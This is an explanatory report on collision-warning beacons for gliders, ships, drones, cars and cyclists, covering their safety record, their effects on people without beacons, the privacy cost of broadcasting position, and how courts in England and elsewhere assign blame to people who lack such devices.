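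Congestion limits how many people a scheme can protect. The study's model suggests that 1090 MHz, the frequency that most crewed aircraft use, has enough capacity until about 2040, when about 2,100 aircraft would be transmitting over Britain. After that, radar would increasingly fail to get replies from transponders. The BGA objects that the model assumed only a third to a half of the message rate in the international standard, so the frequency could reach its limit sooner. It would be easy to rerun the model with a different message rate.

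### Glider collisions before and after FLARM

FLARM has the best record of any beacon in this section. Each unit calculates and broadcasts its position, and predicts whether its path will cross that of any other FLARM-equipped glider nearby. It warns of the danger but doesn't tell the pilot how to avoid it. British glider pilots began to adopt it in about 2006, and a large proportion of gliders had it by 2016. The AAIB's *G-KADS and G-CLXG* (2024), a report on a fatal collision, found that no two gliders collided in the UK between 2 September 2014 and 16 August 2023. It judged that FLARM was likely a significant factor in the decline in collisions but warned that the sample was small.

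Luck alone is unlikely to explain why no gliders collided with each other from 2015 to 2023. There were 14 such collisions from the start of 2003 to September 2014, or about 1.2 a year, and at that rate nine years would produce about 11. But private flying of all kinds in Britain averaged about a third less in 2015 to 2023 than in 2003 to 2014, according to AAIB figures. Halving the number of gliders in an area roughly quarters the number of pairs that could collide, so a drop of a third would reduce the expected 11 collisions to about five. The chance of seeing none when five are expected is under 1%.

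That calculation generously assumes that glider flying declined in step with all private flying and that the nine-year period was chosen in advance. In fact, the AAIB noticed the gap only because a collision ended it. The calculation also can't separate the effect of FLARM from other changes, such as those in training or the way clubs run competitions. The timing does fit a device that works only when both aircraft carry it, since at 50% carriage FLARM covers only a quarter of pairs, and most of the benefit comes late. FLARM probably prevented some collisions, but the record doesn't show how many.

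Two fatal collisions happened within ten months of each other, and all four gliders had FLARM. Once nearly every glider carries the device, nearly every collision will involve gliders that have it, so this is weaker evidence against FLARM than it seems. In one of them, on 17 August 2023, two gliders in a competition were circling in the same rising air near Melton Mowbray when one turned inside the other, and each was probably in the other's blind spot. According to the manufacturer's modelling, the pilots would have had four to five seconds of warning if their alerts were on. Gliders that share rising air trigger alarms constantly, so competition pilots have reason to limit the alerts, and the maker of the cockpit displays advises them to.

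The second collision happened on 25 May 2024 at Hinton-in-the-Hedges, 20 to 30 feet above the runway. The AAIB's *G-DJMD and G-DCTB* (2025) found that both FLARM units had satisfactory range and no significant blind spots, but the AAIB could not establish whether either pilot received an alert. Witnesses heard no position calls from either pilot. Airfields are generally difficult for warning devices. The BGA cites a European trial of ADS-B warnings in which pilots at Dundee got spurious alerts while they were trying to fly, look out and listen to the controller. It also cites a 2014 review that found 56% of collisions between powered aircraft happened at or near an airfield.

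FLARM does not warn pilots about aircraft outside its scheme. On 5 September 2025, near Cambridge, a glider with FLARM came close to a Yak-18T, a powered aeroplane with no traffic-warning system. The glider pilot got no alert, according to *Airprox Report No 2025197* from the UK Airprox Board, which reviews near misses in Britain.

### Noticing people who send no signal

Once most people transmit, pilots, drivers and others who look out for them may become worse at noticing people who don't. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999), in *Target Cueing in Visual Search*, found that marking targets on a display helped people find them but drew attention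 away from unexpected ones. Neither experiment involved beacons, but a pilot or driver whose screen marks nearly everyone faces a similar task.

Aviation evidence supports the same conclusion, though it comes from interviews and incident reports. The CAA study drew on ten focus groups with 46 pilots, drone operators and air traffic staff. The main hazard they identified was a traffic display that looks complete when it isn't. In one near miss the study reviewed, a pilot saw an aircraft on the display, found it by eye and turned to avoid it, then came close to a third aircraft that the display could not detect. The study also found that alerts clearly help pilots find other aircraft faster by showing them where to look. People without beacons miss out on this benefit and bear most of the extra risk.

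In January 2014, the cargo ship Rickmers Dubai hit a barge under tow in the Dover Strait. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that the ship's officer of the watch had relied solely on AIS to avoid other vessels, and the tug was not transmitting an AIS signal. One case can't show whether AIS makes watchkeepers less attentive on average. Its overall effect on collisions is hard to measure because nearly all large international ships had to fit it by the end of 2004, which left no similar ships without it for comparison.

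Software can develop the same weakness without any lapse of attention. Suppose that a car's camera picks up a shape that is equally likely to be a cyclist or a road sign, and the car receives no radio signal. If a share *c* of cyclists transmit and signs never do, the chance that the shape is a cyclist becomes

(1 − *c*) / (2 − *c*)

Suppose a car detects an object that would have a 50% chance of being a cyclist if no cyclists carried beacons. If the object sends no signal, that chance falls to 41% when 30% of cyclists carry beacons, and to about 5% when 95% do. The calculation is correct, and a car that acted on it would brake less often for cyclists without beacons as more of the others bought them. A system that learns from recorded traffic could pick up this pattern without anyone programming it.

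Developers can keep a radio receiver from making a car more likely to miss people without beacons. They can let a signal raise the car's estimate that a person is present without letting silence lower it, though the car will then brake more often for road signs. They can also delete the radio data from some of the training examples, so that the system learns to work from the camera alone. A regulator could check for the problem by measuring the miss rate for people without beacons before and after the maker adds a receiver. An overall miss rate would hide the problem, because the number of people without beacons shrinks as their risk grows.

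A drone that relies only on ADS-B can't detect aircraft that don't broadcast it, however many others do. Wider use of ADS-B could still increase the risk to pilots without it. If it led a regulator to allow ten times as many drone flights, those pilots would meet ten times as many drones that can't detect their aircraft.

### Failures that the carrier may not notice

A beacon can stop protecting its owner without the owner noticing. A cyclist may not realize that the battery has died, because a device that only transmits cannot show whether cars detect it. A poorly mounted antenna can also fail unnoticed in some directions, as can a radar reflector that tilts.

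Devices that receive signals can be checked using their own logs. The AAIB used FLARM logs from past flights to confirm that both gliders at Melton Mowbray had good range. According to the British Gliding Association's *CAA electronic conspicuity consultation*, the CAA plans to verify transmissions from the ground, although owners would remain responsible for correct installation and working equipment. Warnings of failure can be distracting. Pilots told the CAA study that when a device failed or lost its signal, they had looked down to fix it instead of watching the sky. The study also found that ordinary phones and tablets are too hard to read in bright light to meet the standard for an urgent warning, so a pilot can miss an alert from a device that is working.

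Jamming can disable many beacons at once. ADS-B, FLARM and phone apps all depend on satellite positioning, so a jammer that blocks the satellite signals can leave every nearby device without a reliable position. Spoofing, which feeds devices false satellite signals, is harder to notice because the device keeps transmitting, but with the wrong position. According to the CAA study, both problems have become much more common in recent years. The BGA complains that the British mandate doesn't appear to consider what pilots should do during jamming that the authorities have announced in advance.

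The study's remedy is *multilateration*. Three or more ground stations receive the same transmission and use the small differences in arrival time to calculate where it came from, without relying on the position in the message. The stations could then detect a false position, or send the true position to a pilot whose satellite receiver has failed. But the method needs several stations within range, and it can't locate an aircraft that transmits nothing.

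## What do people give up by broadcasting their position?

A beacon has to transmit to everyone in range because a collision can come from any direction. Anyone with a receiver gets the same message and can store it for years. A tanker's owner loses little, but a trawler's skipper may reveal the season's best fishing ground. Someone hiding from a violent ex-partner could be in far greater danger if their bicycle broadcasts where it is kept overnight.

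### Fishing grounds and pirates

Volunteers and companies run AIS receivers on shore, satellites pick up signals from the open ocean, and websites such as MarineTraffic show ships' positions to anyone. In December 2004, the month of the final deadline for large international ships to install AIS, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee condemned publishing AIS data on the web as a threat to the security of ships and ports. Websites kept publishing the data because IMO has no power over people who own receivers.

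A fishing vessel that broadcasts its position also reveals when and where it fishes. Kroodsma and colleagues (2018), in *Tracking the global footprint of fisheries*, used 22 billion AIS messages to follow more than 70,000 industrial fishing vessels, with software that inferred from each vessel's movements when it was fishing. Governments and campaigners use maps made this way to catch illegal fishing, which benefits the public. But the same messages also reveal good spots that skippers spent years finding.

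Some crews therefore switch off AIS, the system that broadcasts their position. Welch and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, estimated that this hid up to 6% of fishing vessels' activity, or more than 4.9 million hours. They inferred from the locations of the gaps that some crews may have been hiding from competitors or pirates, and they also linked gaps to waters with a reputation for illegal fishing.

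The SOLAS convention requires ships to keep AIS on at all times, with a narrow exception for agreements that protect navigational information. IMO's 2015 guidelines let a master switch it off if transmitting might endanger the ship's safety or security, for example by revealing its position to pirates. The master should log the reason and switch it back on once the danger has passed. The EU gives masters of fishing boats similar discretion in exceptional circumstances. Neither the guidelines nor the EU rule accepts commercial secrecy as a reason.

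Switching off the transmitter also hides the ship from other ships and from naval patrols. During the Somali piracy crisis, the shipping industry's 2011 guidance recommended that ships keep transmitting in the high-risk area but send only their identity, position, course, speed, navigational status and safety information, leaving out details such as the destination.

### Landing fees and taxes

An ADS-B message normally carries a code that identifies the aircraft, and the public US aircraft registry links that code to an owner. An airport with a receiver can therefore send a bill without anyone watching the runway. More than 100 US airports have signed up for PlanePass, a billing service that uses ADS-B data among other methods (AIN, *Airports Using ADS-B Tracking To Assess Aircraft Fees Still Draws Ire*, 2026). Los Angeles County uses the data to find aircraft whose owners owe property tax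 (Walsh, *California Pilots Challenge Use of ADS-B Data for Aircraft Taxes*, 2026).

Landing fees cost the most for people who land often. In *Protect Parachute Operations from Unintended Use of ADS-B* (2026), Parachutist asks skydivers to support a ban because their aircraft make so many flights. At a hypothetical $10 a landing, an owner who flies once a week would pay $520 a year. The operator of a skydiving aircraft that makes 20 trips a day, 100 days a year, would pay $20,000, which is three to ten times what many owners paid for the transmitter.

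The airports reasonably reply that the fee pays for a runway, and that the transmitter only makes an existing debt easier to collect. Airports Council, which represents them, called the proposed federal ban an attempt by some private pilots "to evade the fees they lawfully owe". The American Association of Airport Executives adds that the fees fund safety projects, according to AVweb's *Airports Object To ADS-B Landing Fee Limits In Safety Bill*.

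Billing based on ADS-B data gives pilots a reason to avoid the equipment. Much rural airspace doesn't require ADS-B Out, so an owner who buys it voluntarily may start receiving bills that a neighbour without it doesn't get. In FLYING's *FAA Administrator on ADS-B Billing*, FAA head Bryan Bedford objects to uses of the data that could encourage pilots to disable safety equipment.

Montana, Florida and Louisiana have restricted the use of ADS-B data to charge for landings. Florida's law took effect on 1 July 2026 and covers privately operated aircraft of up to 12,499 pounds (AVweb, *Florida Lawmakers Target ADS-B Use For Landing Fees*). Louisiana's law also covers taxes (Ryan (2026), *Louisiana Governor Signs Ban on ADS-B Billing*). Airports in these states can still charge for landings if they identify the aircraft some other way. After Florida's ban, the city of Kissimmee proposed cameras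 that identify aircraft, along with higher landing fees for aeroplanes (Ryan (2026), *Kissimmee Proposes Cameras After ADS-B Billing Ban*). Under that plan, the airport would pay for its own cameras instead of relying on transmitters that owners bought.

Federal law restricts only the FAA's use of ADS-B data. Since 2024 the agency has not been able to open an investigation of a pilot based solely on that data, except in criminal cases. It may still consult the data once a complaint gives it another reason to investigate. AOPA has described the restriction as a ban on using the data to investigate pilots, according to AIN's *AOPA Asks FAA to Block ADS-B Tracking for Fees* (2024), which overstates what the law does.

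Two bills would go further. The Pilot and Aircraft Privacy Act, introduced in June 2025, would bar the use of ADS-B data for landing fees and for enforcement unrelated to safety (AIN's *New Pilot Privacy Bill Would Curb ADS-B Misuse* (2025)). Section 105 of the ALERT Act, which the House passed in April, would bar anyone from using the data to identify an aircraft and obtain revenue from its owner or operator without consent (U.S. House of Representatives' *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026)). The section would also extend the limit on investigations to every federal, state, local, territorial and tribal official.

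The Senate's ROTOR Act had no such clause in late October, according to AIN. Negotiators announced a merged bill on 7 December, but Walsh's account of its contents doesn't mention billing, so it isn't clear whether section 105 survived.

### Private jets

Section 105 would not help a passenger who wants privacy, since people who publish flights don't bill the owner. Jack Sweeney, then a college student in Florida, posted the movements of Elon Musk's jet on Twitter until the company, which Musk had just bought, suspended the account in December 2022. Taylor Swift's lawyers threatened Sweeney with legal action a year later, citing her fear of stalkers.

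The FAA offers three protections, each with a hole in it.

1. Under the Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed programme, websites that take the FAA's own data feed agree to hide listed aircraft. ADS-B Exchange, a site that collects signals from volunteers' receivers, has made no such promise.
2. An owner can get a temporary code that the public registry doesn't link to the aircraft. It works only in US-controlled airspace, and an observer can match the code to the jet by noting where it lands. Sweeney identified Musk's jet again after it began using one.
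3. Since March 2025, owners have been able to ask the FAA to remove their names and addresses from its public registry pages. Older copies of the registry are still in circulation.

Hiding these flights also deprives the public of useful information. In 2016 BuzzFeed News used flight-tracking data to map surveillance aircraft that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security were flying over American cities. A rule that hid every flight from the public would have prevented that reporting.

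### Drone pilots

Drone pilots also have to broadcast. Under the FAA's January 2021 Remote ID rule, most drones over 0.55 pounds (250 grams) must transmit a serial number, position, altitude and speed throughout the flight. A drone with Remote ID built in also transmits the position of its control station, which is usually where the pilot is standing. An older drone with an add-on module sends its take-off point instead. If the signal fails, the pilot must land as soon as practicable. Drones without Remote ID may fly only within the pilot's sight and inside areas the FAA has recognised for the purpose.

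Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can read the message a drone broadcasts, so a neighbour angry about the drone can find its pilot in a field within minutes. The owner's name stays in a non-public register, which the FAA can match to a serial number only for enforcement. The registry for ordinary aircraft shows owners' names by default, but nobody can walk up to them in flight.

Tyler Brennan, a drone pilot and drone shop owner, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the rule. He argued that it amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant and so violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. According to the law firm Troutman (2022), he objected that the rule applies even to someone who flies below the tree line on their own land.

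In *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (2022), the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the FAA's rule requiring drones to broadcast their location. Brennan challenged the rule as a whole, before anyone had enforced it against him. The judges held that pilots fly drones almost entirely in public view and so have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their location during the flight. They accepted the FAA's comparison with a licence plate but acknowledged that, unlike with a plate, people too far away to see the drone can still read its signal.

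The court did not decide whether the police could use Remote ID to follow one pilot continuously, or to locate a pilot inside a home, because Brennan hadn't shown that either had happened or was about to. The question matters because the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's phone-location records. The Remote ID rule doesn't provide for storing the messages, and the FAA said in 2021 that it had no plans to collect them. A beacon scheme that logged everyone's movements would be harder to defend on the reasoning in *Brennan*. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government but not companies or neighbours.

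Remote ID is the clearest case of a machine's operator giving up privacy so that the machine can be detected. But its main use is to hold drone pilots accountable. Few crewed aircraft can receive the signal, so a glider pilot still gets little warning of a drone.

### Phones, bicycles and changing names

A beacon that sends ten messages a second transmits 12,000 positions during a 20-minute ride. Only a few of them are needed to identify the rider. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people, with locations recorded only to the nearest mast and hour. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people. A bicycle's trips also begin and end in the same places, so a listener could guess the rider's home and employer without knowing the rider's name.

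V2X uses temporary certificates to make cars harder to track. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht et al., 2018) describes the American design. One organisation checks that a device is entitled to certificates but can't read them, and another signs them without learning which device they are for, so neither organisation alone can link a message to a car. Each car gets 20 certificates a week and typically switches between them every five minutes.

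A car driven for an hour a day would switch certificates about 84 times a week, using each one about four times. Someone who recorded the same certificate at a junction on Monday and Thursday would know that the same car had passed twice. The car would use new certificates the following week.

A determined listener can also keep following a car when it switches certificates. If one certificate disappears and a new one appears a tenth of a second later, just over a metre further along the road, with the same speed, heading and vehicle size, both almost certainly belong to the same car. In *Privacy in Inter-Vehicular Networks*, Wiedersheim and colleagues (2010) found that someone listening across a whole area could reconstruct long journeys for most of the vehicles in it.

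Tracking a vehicle throughout an area by its broadcasts takes a lot of receivers, but even a few can reveal something about where it goes. Petit and colleagues (2015), in *Connected Vehicles*, placed two receivers on a Dutch university campus and followed a security vehicle for 16 days. They could identify the part of the campus it was in 78% of the time and the exact road 40% of the time. They tested only one vehicle in a small area, so the percentages wouldn't transfer to a city.

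Cars could break the trail by going silent for a few seconds each time they switch certificates. But in three seconds at 50 km/h, a car travels 42 metres without being detectable by radio. A cyclist who relies on a beacon to be noticed at a junction might need it during such a silence. The added privacy reduces protection, and no choice of certificate avoids this trade-off.

Sending positions through the mobile network instead, as the Garmin and Waze alerts do, hides them from people with radio receivers but gives them to a company the cyclist has to trust. In November 2017 the fitness company Strava published a map of its users' combined activity, and in January 2018 analysts noticed that soldiers' jogging routes showed the outlines of military bases. Strava had removed the names, but routes on a remote base could only belong to the people stationed there.

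European regulators have treated pseudonyms as only a partial solution. In October 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, a body of the EU's national data-protection authorities, concluded that V2X messages are personal data even without a name attached. It recommended a specific EU law authorising the transmissions. *Cooperative Intelligent Transport Systems and the New General Data Protection Regulation*, a 2018 paper, interprets the opinion as pointing to serious flaws in a design that broadcasts unencrypted data to everyone in range.

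The European Commission adopted rules for connected vehicles in March 2019 and asked the Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board, for a formal opinion. The Board (2019) pointed to the comments it had already made. Member states rejected the rules in July 2019, mainly because of a dispute over radio technology. V2X cars in Europe therefore transmit under general data-protection law, without the specific legislation the regulators had asked for. In later guidelines on connected vehicles, the Board tells companies to collect location data only when absolutely necessary.

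### Safeguards that exist and safeguards that don't

Four kinds of safeguard could limit what a beacon reveals, and each exists somewhere in part.

| Safeguard | Where it is in force | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous signals | V2X cars change certificates; US pilots using the 978 MHz frequency may send a temporary code if they have no flight plan and use no air traffic control services | Listeners can link signals by path, or by where a trip starts and ends |
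| Short range | Remote ID, V2X and FLARM use low-powered radio | Volunteers or companies can link many cheap receivers into a network |
| No storage | The FAA doesn't plan to keep Remote ID messages; EU law limits how long organisations may keep personal data | The Remote ID rule doesn't stop private listeners from recording |
| Limits on use | The 2024 US limit on FAA investigations; the fee laws in Montana, Florida and Louisiana | Publication, lawsuits and most commercial uses |

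In January 2026 the FAA asked about anonymous portable beacons, which suggests that it could extend the first safeguard to more pilots. FLARM offers a voluntary version of the third safeguard. A glider pilot can set the device to send a "no track" request with each position. The Open Glider Network, a volunteer network of ground receivers, honours the request, but other networks don't have to.

No country appears to restrict a compulsory position signal to collision avoidance alone. A strict rule of that kind would also keep the data from accident investigators, rescuers and people who look for illegal fishing. Aviation already has a model for a narrower rule. US law lets investigators listen to cockpit voice recordings, which capture what airline pilots say at work, but bars the NTSB from publishing them and restricts their use in lawsuits.

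## Who is held responsible when someone without a beacon is hit?

A person who leaves a beacon at home keeps some privacy but could lose part of their compensation after a crash, even if no law requires the device. English courts settled in 1975 that they could reduce the damages of people who had not worn a seat belt, though Parliament did not require drivers to wear one until 1983. Pedestrians in America and cyclists in Britain had already fought a similar shift of responsibility and lost.

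### Jaywalking

In the early years of the car, most Americans thought of city streets as places for walking and playing. When cars hit pedestrians, "it was always the driver's fault", the historian Peter Norton says in an article from the University of Virginia (2006). He is describing public opinion, not jury verdicts.

Motorists' organisations set out to change that opinion. *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, an extract from Norton's book *Fighting Traffic*, quotes Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, who wanted city people to accept that streets were made for vehicles. He warned that publicity about deaths could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars. In 1923 more than 40,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for such a restriction, a law requiring every car to have a device that limited it to 25 mph. Car dealers and the local motor club campaigned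 against the law, and voters rejected it.

*Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) traces the word "jaywalker" through these years. A "jay" was a country person who didn't know how to behave in a city, so the word mocked people for walking where they had always walked. Police and Boy Scouts handed out cards explaining the new offence. In 1925 Los Angeles adopted an ordinance requiring pedestrians to use crossings on busy streets, and other cities copied it. By 1930 people routinely used the word for behaviour that nobody had previously objected to.

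History News Network reports that police in Los Angeles were still ticketing tens of thousands of pedestrians a year for jaywalking, with fines of up to $250. Since 2023 California has let its police stop jaywalkers only when there is an immediate danger of a collision. Britain never made jaywalking a general offence.

ETA's *Bicycle beaconisation's the name, high-tech victim blaming's the game* (2023) compares the jaywalking campaigns with current beacon proposals. The comparison is fair about who gets the blame, but jaywalking laws restricted where people could walk and didn't make them carry anything, so bicycle lights are a closer match.

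### Rear lights in Britain

British cyclists argued for more than 25 years that they shouldn't have to carry a red rear lamp. Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, shows how often the rule changed.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| August 1919 | The government revokes its wartime order on vehicle lights |
| November 1920 | An order requiring rear lamps on bicycles is in force again, and the transport minister decides to make it permanent |
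| 1927 | Parliament lets cyclists carry a red reflector instead of the lamp |
| 1934 | Parliament requires a white patch as well as the reflector |
| Second World War | Blackout rules make the lamp compulsory |
| 1945 | Parliament abolishes the reflector option, so the lamp stays compulsory in peacetime |

According to Hansard (1920), 42 town councils, the police and the transport workers' union wanted to keep the wartime rules, while nearly all the objections came from eight cycling clubs. The clubs objected on grounds of responsibility as well as inconvenience. In Hansard (1920), the MP Sir Keith Fraser argues that a driver coming from behind has a duty to have headlamps strong enough to see what is ahead in time to stop. He adds that the rear lamp would be the first thing to break in a collision, so the driver could then say that it had not been lit. A driver today could make the same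 claim about a cyclist's smashed beacon.

By the 1930s the Cyclists' Touring Club, the largest British cycling body, was warning that rear lamps would encourage faster and more dangerous driving, according to Bez (2015), an essay on safety devices. Road casualties had risen from 139,000 in 1926 to 239,000 in 1934. The Spectator (1939) describes a joint letter from cycling organisations about 71,622 accidents that officials had reviewed. In 8,294 of them, something ran into the back of a bicycle. Of those, 3,509 happened in the dark, and only 80 involved a defective reflector or no rear warning at all. The organisations concluded that a missing rear lamp had caused none.

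Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem. About 42% of the rear collisions happened in the dark, but presumably a much smaller share of cycling did. Officials also had little reason to record a missing lamp as the cause when the law let cyclists ride without one.

The minister introducing the final bill replied that it was little comfort to a dead cyclist's relatives "to be able to say that it was the other man's fault" (Hansard, 1944). In the Commons debate of February 1945, Philip Noel-Baker said that the bill's only purpose was safety (Hansard, 1945). Opponents complained that lamps were unreliable, that manufacturers could not supply 10 million cyclists, and that drivers could easily transfer liability, as *Commercial Motor* reported in "The Promise of Spring". The bill passed without amendment.

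On 22 February 1945, the Commons debated the cycle-lamp bill immediately after the bill that became the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act (Hansard, 1945). Before that Act, injured people could lose their whole claim if their own carelessness had contributed to the accident. Parliament therefore created a new way for cyclists to be at fault in the same year that it made partial fault less damaging to a claim.

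### Seat belts and helmets

*Contributory negligence* means an injured person's own carelessness that helped cause the harm. Under the 1945 Act's main provision, reprinted by the law firm RWK Goodman (2018), courts must reduce the damages by whatever is "just and equitable" given the person's share of responsibility. The defendant has to prove that the injured person failed to take reasonable care and that this failure made the injury more likely or worse.

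Courts can reduce an injured person's damages for failing to take a precaution, even if the law didn't require it. In *Froom v Butcher*, a case about someone injured while not wearing a seat belt, the trial judge refused in 1974 to make a deduction because many sensible people still disagreed about belts. The Court of Appeal took the opposite view a year later and set a scale that judges still use, as its 2015 decision in *Pearson v Anwar* confirmed. The deduction is 25% if a belt would have prevented the injury, 15% if it would have made the injury a good deal less severe, and nothing if it would have made no difference.

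Insurers have tried for years to apply the same scale to cyclists without helmets. The law firm Weightmans describes the results in its review, *Cycle helmets and contributory negligence revisited*.

| Case | Missing precaution | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| *Capps v Miller* (1989) | Motorcyclist's helmet not fastened | 10% |
| *Smith v Finch* (2009) | Cycle helmet | None |
| *Reynolds v Strutt & Parker* (2011) | Cycle helmet, combined with reckless riding in a race | Two-thirds |
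| *Sinclair v Joyner* (2015) | Cycle helmet | None for the helmet |

In *Smith v Finch* (2009), the High Court judge accepted in principle that a cyclist without a helmet could be at fault. But helmets give effective protection only up to 12 mph, and the cyclist's head had hit the ground faster than that, so wearing one would not have helped. In *Sinclair v Joyner*, the driver's lawyers brought no medical evidence that a helmet would have reduced the injury. Cycle Law Scotland's article on the case quotes the judge agreeing that no court had yet reduced a cyclist's damages for not wearing a helmet. The Cycling Silk (2015), a barrister's blog, points out that the court in *Reynolds* had done so, but calls that case wholly exceptional.

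In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned a 20% deduction from the damages of a cyclist who had not worn a helmet, apparently influenced by research showing that only 11% of the country's urban cyclists wore one. On that reasoning, the carriage rate, the share of people who have the device, affects the law as well as the physical protection. Courts are unlikely to expect people to carry a beacon that hardly anyone has, but each purchase makes that expectation slightly more reasonable.

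Most claims settle before a judge hears them, so the discount on compensation that insurers think they can get also matters. Weightmans reports that parties routinely agree a discount of about 25% for a missing helmet, even though the reported cases offer little support for it. Gatehouse Chambers' *How Smith v Finch has been run over by a Boris bike* (2023) suggests that the discount is shrinking and that an insurer would now be glad to get 20%.

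### Dark clothing

Clothing is more like a beacon than a helmet is, because clothing and beacons both affect whether the driver notices the person at all. The leading English case is the High Court's *Probert v Moore* (2012). Bethany Probert, aged 13, was walking home from a riding stable at about 5 p.m. in December, on an unlit lane with no pavement, in dark clothes and earphones. Paul Moore hit her at more than 50 mph. The judge thought a prudent driver would not have exceeded 40 or 45 mph there.

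Moore's lawyers argued that she should have worn a high-visibility jacket, but the judge did not reduce her damages. He said that expecting an ordinary 13-year-old to borrow a jacket or torch from the stables would be asking for "a paragon of prudence". He also doubted that a jacket would have helped, because Moore had been concentrating on oncoming headlights. He thought a prudent adult might consider reflective clothing but declined to decide whether an adult without it would be at fault.

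The insurer appealed. Churchill (2013) accepted that its driver was largely responsible but questioned whether the girl should bear no blame. Gatehouse Chambers' *Pedestrians, contributory negligence and the current state of the law* (2013) noted that the lack of a law requiring high-visibility clothing would not settle the matter, just as the lack of a seat belt law had not. It added that drivers have little excuse for hitting parked cars, skips or trees, which don't wear reflective clothing either. The insurer then settled, according to Insurance Post's *Direct Line Group reaches settlement over Bethany Probert compensation claim*, so the Court of Appeal never ruled.

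Adults without lights do worse in court. Bolt Burdon Kemp's *Courts and Contributory Negligence of Cyclists* describes *Callier v Deacon* (2009), in which a cyclist had stopped on a dark road at 11 p.m. to text his mother. He had no lamp and wore dark clothing, and the judge put 55% of the blame on him. The driver still had to pay 45% of the damages. Anthony Gold's *Can an injured unlit cyclist claim compensation?* quotes the judge as saying that "a driver cannot excuse himself by saying that the cyclist was unlit."

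Courts rarely separate the effect of optional equipment from that of compulsory lights. In January 2026 a Dublin judge cut a cyclist's €50,000 award for a brain injury to €10,000, according to The Irish Times' *Cyclists have become a nightmare in Dublin* (2026). The cyclist wore no helmet or high-visibility vest, had no lights, and turned across following traffic without signalling. The report doesn't show how much of the 80% reduction was due to the missing vest. In an earlier Irish case, a man who said he had worn a high-visibility vest lost his whole claim because his electric bicycle had no lights, according to The Irish Times' *Cyclist loses damages claim over injuries in collision with car*.

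Being hard to see can also defeat a claim outright. In the High Court case *Maina Kumari Rai v Advantage Insurance Company Limited* (2026), a driver turned right into a slip road at night and hit a woman who was crossing it, causing a serious brain injury. She and her sister wore dark, non-reflective clothing and had come from an unlit bridge. The judge found that a reasonably careful driver would not necessarily have seen them before they stepped into the road. The driver was therefore not proved careless, and the injured woman received nothing.

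The clothing was one of several reasons. The car's windscreen pillar had probably hidden her for part of the turn, and neither side could establish exactly where the car hit her. The judge also found that she had looked the wrong way. But the case shows a second way a missing beacon could matter. A driver whose car normally warns of cyclists might argue that a careful person would have relied on the system and seen no reason to slow down. If the judge agreed, the cyclist would receive no compensation, because the 25% limit for seat belts applies only after the cyclist has proved the driver at fault.

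### The T.J. Hooper

Defendants can also be at fault for lacking a device that no law requires. The best-known authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a U.S. Second Circuit case about tugs. In March 1928 the tugs Hooper and Montrose were each towing three coal barges north along the Atlantic coast. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, ran into a gale off New Jersey, and each lost the last barge in its tow.

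By the time the weather bureau broadcast a warning that evening, four other tows had taken shelter, at least partly because of the morning forecast. The tugs Hooper and Montrose missed the warning because their radio receivers, which belonged to the crews, were broken. The court held that the tugs were unseaworthy without working receivers. Because the barges were leaky, the tug owner had to pay only half the barge owner's loss and shared liability for the cargo.

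The tug owner argued that the industry had not generally adopted receivers. Judge Learned Hand replied that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new equipment, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

The trial judge in *New England Coal and Coke Co v Northern Barge Corp* (1931) found that radio use was almost universal on coastwise tugs, though the crews generally brought their own sets. Summaries often say that few tugs had radios, which is misleading, because it was the owners who rarely supplied them. On appeal, Hand found that only one company did so, and he ruled that the others had been "too slack".

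The case is often used to show that courts can require a precaution before it becomes customary, and a defendant could try to use it against a cyclist without a beacon. But Hand's reasons apply poorly to the cyclist. A radio receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it warned the crew of dangers they could learn about "in no other way". In Europe, about one car in a hundred has V2X, so a cyclist's transmitter would reach hardly any of the cars it meets.

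The ruling also concerned a commercial operator with other people's property in its care, and the device it lacked was a receiver. Hand set aside a statute on transmitters because ships used transmitters to call for help, not to get news. The tug owner is therefore more like a carmaker that leaves out a second sensor, or a drone firm that doesn't fit a receiver for gliders' beacons, than a person without a beacon. Following industry practice might not be a defence for either company.

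### Dutch and French law

Some countries limit how far a victim's carelessness can count against them. In the Netherlands, article 185 of the Road Traffic Act makes the owner of a motor vehicle liable for injuring someone outside one, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, unless the accident was beyond the driver's control. To use this defence, the driver must have done nothing wrong, and any mistake by the victim must have been so unlikely that the driver didn't need to allow for it. Wearing dark clothing on a dark road would seldom count as that unlikely.

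The Dutch Supreme Court added fixed minimums for compensation in the early 1990s. A victim under 14 recovers full damages, and an older victim recovers at least half, unless the victim acted deliberately or with recklessness close to intent. The minimums don't apply if the accident was beyond the driver's control.

France's 1985 Badinter law went further. Pedestrians, cyclists and passengers receive full compensation for bodily injury unless their own inexcusable fault was the only cause of the accident. Victims under 16 or over 70, and those with a disability of at least 80%, receive it even then, unless they deliberately sought the injury.

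The French threshold is high but can be met. In 1995 the country's highest civil court denied compensation to a drunken man who had stood in the middle of an unlit road at night, in the rain, to make a car stop and take him home. The court mentioned his dark clothing and that a coach had just narrowly missed him, but the clothing alone would not have been enough.

Applying these rules to the Dublin cyclist's €50,000 shows the difference most clearly, leaving aside that courts in each country value injuries differently.

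| System | Most that the court could deduct | Least the cyclist would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland (actual result) | No fixed limit; 80% in this case | €10,000 |
| Netherlands | 50%, without near-deliberate recklessness | €25,000 |
| France | Nothing, without inexcusable fault as the sole cause | €50,000 |

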